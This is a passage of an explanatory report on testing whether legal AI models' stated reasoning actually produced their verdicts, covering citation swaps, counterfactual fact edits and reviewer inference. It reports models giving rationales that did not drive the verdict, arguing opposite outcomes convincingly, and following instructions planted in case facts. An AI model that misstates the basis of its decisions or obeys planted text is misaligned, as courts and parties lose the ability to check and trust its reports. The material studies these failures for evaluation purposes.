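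Sadhu and colleagues also tried swapping in a made-up authority. For the two Qwen models, this changed more human-rights verdicts than swapping in a real one did. That result is hard to interpret because nobody can violate a provision that doesn't exist, so a change from YES to NO may be correct.

The researchers also tracked the models' internal verdicts. In the human-rights cases, no model settled on a verdict before first naming the article, but this means little when the article appears in the first sentence. The rate at which models named the authority again after settling ranged from 0% to 100% and did not match how often their verdicts changed. Repeating an authority's name is, in any event, weak evidence that a model is using the law.

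#### Limits

With 30 cases, Qwen3-14B's 31.0% has a 95% confidence interval from 13.8% to 48.3%, and most of the differences between models could be due to chance. The researchers used one random seed, and their results may not apply to the much larger commercial models of late 2026. The legally trained model was a reconstruction, because its developers had not released the exact base model.

The most basic problem is that replacing the authority also changes the question. Whether the facts violate Article 3 is a different legal issue from whether they violate Article 8, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the citation from the effect of the new question. This is especially true of the Supreme Court task, where the model only had to say whether a case belonged to a subject area. In a separate test on human-rights cases, models often followed instructions that the researchers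 had planted in the facts.

### Changing the fact that supposedly decided the case

A builder can change a fact and keep the legal question the same. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor identified as decisive in the chain of thought. Suppose a model refuses bail and gives two missed court dates as the decisive reason. The builder removes the missed dates, leaves everything else the same and runs both versions at least 20 times. If the model still refuses bail just as often, the missed dates were not decisive.

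The builder should also change facts that the reasoning doesn't mention but that might have affected the verdict, such as the defendant's religion or neighborhood. The test detects only the influence of factors that someone thinks to change. In the loan and hiring study, a language model proposed the factors to test, and this search found influences that earlier manual tests had not covered, including how formally an applicant wrote.

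*JPO* (2026) used edited facts in 500 Chinese criminal cases to test whether a model's cited article, charge or sentence changed as the law requires. The answers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed correctly in 43% of cases before legal training, 61% after ordinary training on examples, and 83% after training with the paper's proposed method. The paper treats this improvement as evidence that the reasoning drives the prediction. The improvement is better evidence that the model responds to legally relevant facts, which it could do even if the written reasoning had no effect.

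### Sound reasons that did not produce the verdict

One reply to all these tests is that faithfulness doesn't matter if the reasons are good. Human judges also leave some of their motives out of their opinions, and an appeal court usually reviews the opinion rather than the judge's state of mind. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a standard that suits this approach, since a reviewer can apply it without knowing anything about the model's internal workings. The reviewer checks whether each authority supports the claim attached to it, given the jurisdiction, date, stage of the case and status of the source. A real citation can fail this test, for example if it is to a dissent.

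In a single case with a clear rule, a lawyer can usually judge the verdict without knowing how the model reached it. If an appeal was due on 1 March and arrived on 5 March, and no exception applies, dismissing it is correct, and a lawyer can confirm this from the file.

Reviewing the stated reasons is a much weaker check where the law allows either result. In the study of 500 split appeals, models wrote competent arguments for opposite verdicts on identical text. A reviewer who saw only one of those arguments could approve it even if something improper had determined the verdict. In the two loan decisions, too, each explanation is acceptable alone, and a reviewer can see the fault only by comparing them.

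Sound reasons also don't predict the next verdict unless the system relies on them. A court that approves 100 well-argued rationales may believe it has approved the policy they describe, when the model is following a different one. Checking the argument also doesn't satisfy a requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied", which the EU's Court of Justice has imposed for automated credit assessments.

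### What a reviewer may infer

| What the reviewer finds | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| The rationale cites the right law and applies it soundly | The verdict is legally defensible | The cited law produced the verdict |
| The rationale doesn't mention religion | The model gave no religious reason | Religion had no influence |
| The rationale contains a legal error | This argument can't justify the verdict | The verdict is wrong, or correcting the error would change it |
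| The thinking text refers to an improper hint | The hint may have mattered, so the case needs a rerun without it | The hint was the only influence |
| The verdict reliably changes when one fact changes | The verdict depends on that fact | The written explanation is complete |

The last row requires access to the system, which the losing party usually won't have. If a court shows the parties only the rationale, they can attack only the argument. To challenge how the system decided, they would also need the exact prompt, the model version and a way to run altered copies of the case.

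A judge who finds the model's argument sound should look for the best argument on the other side before adopting it.
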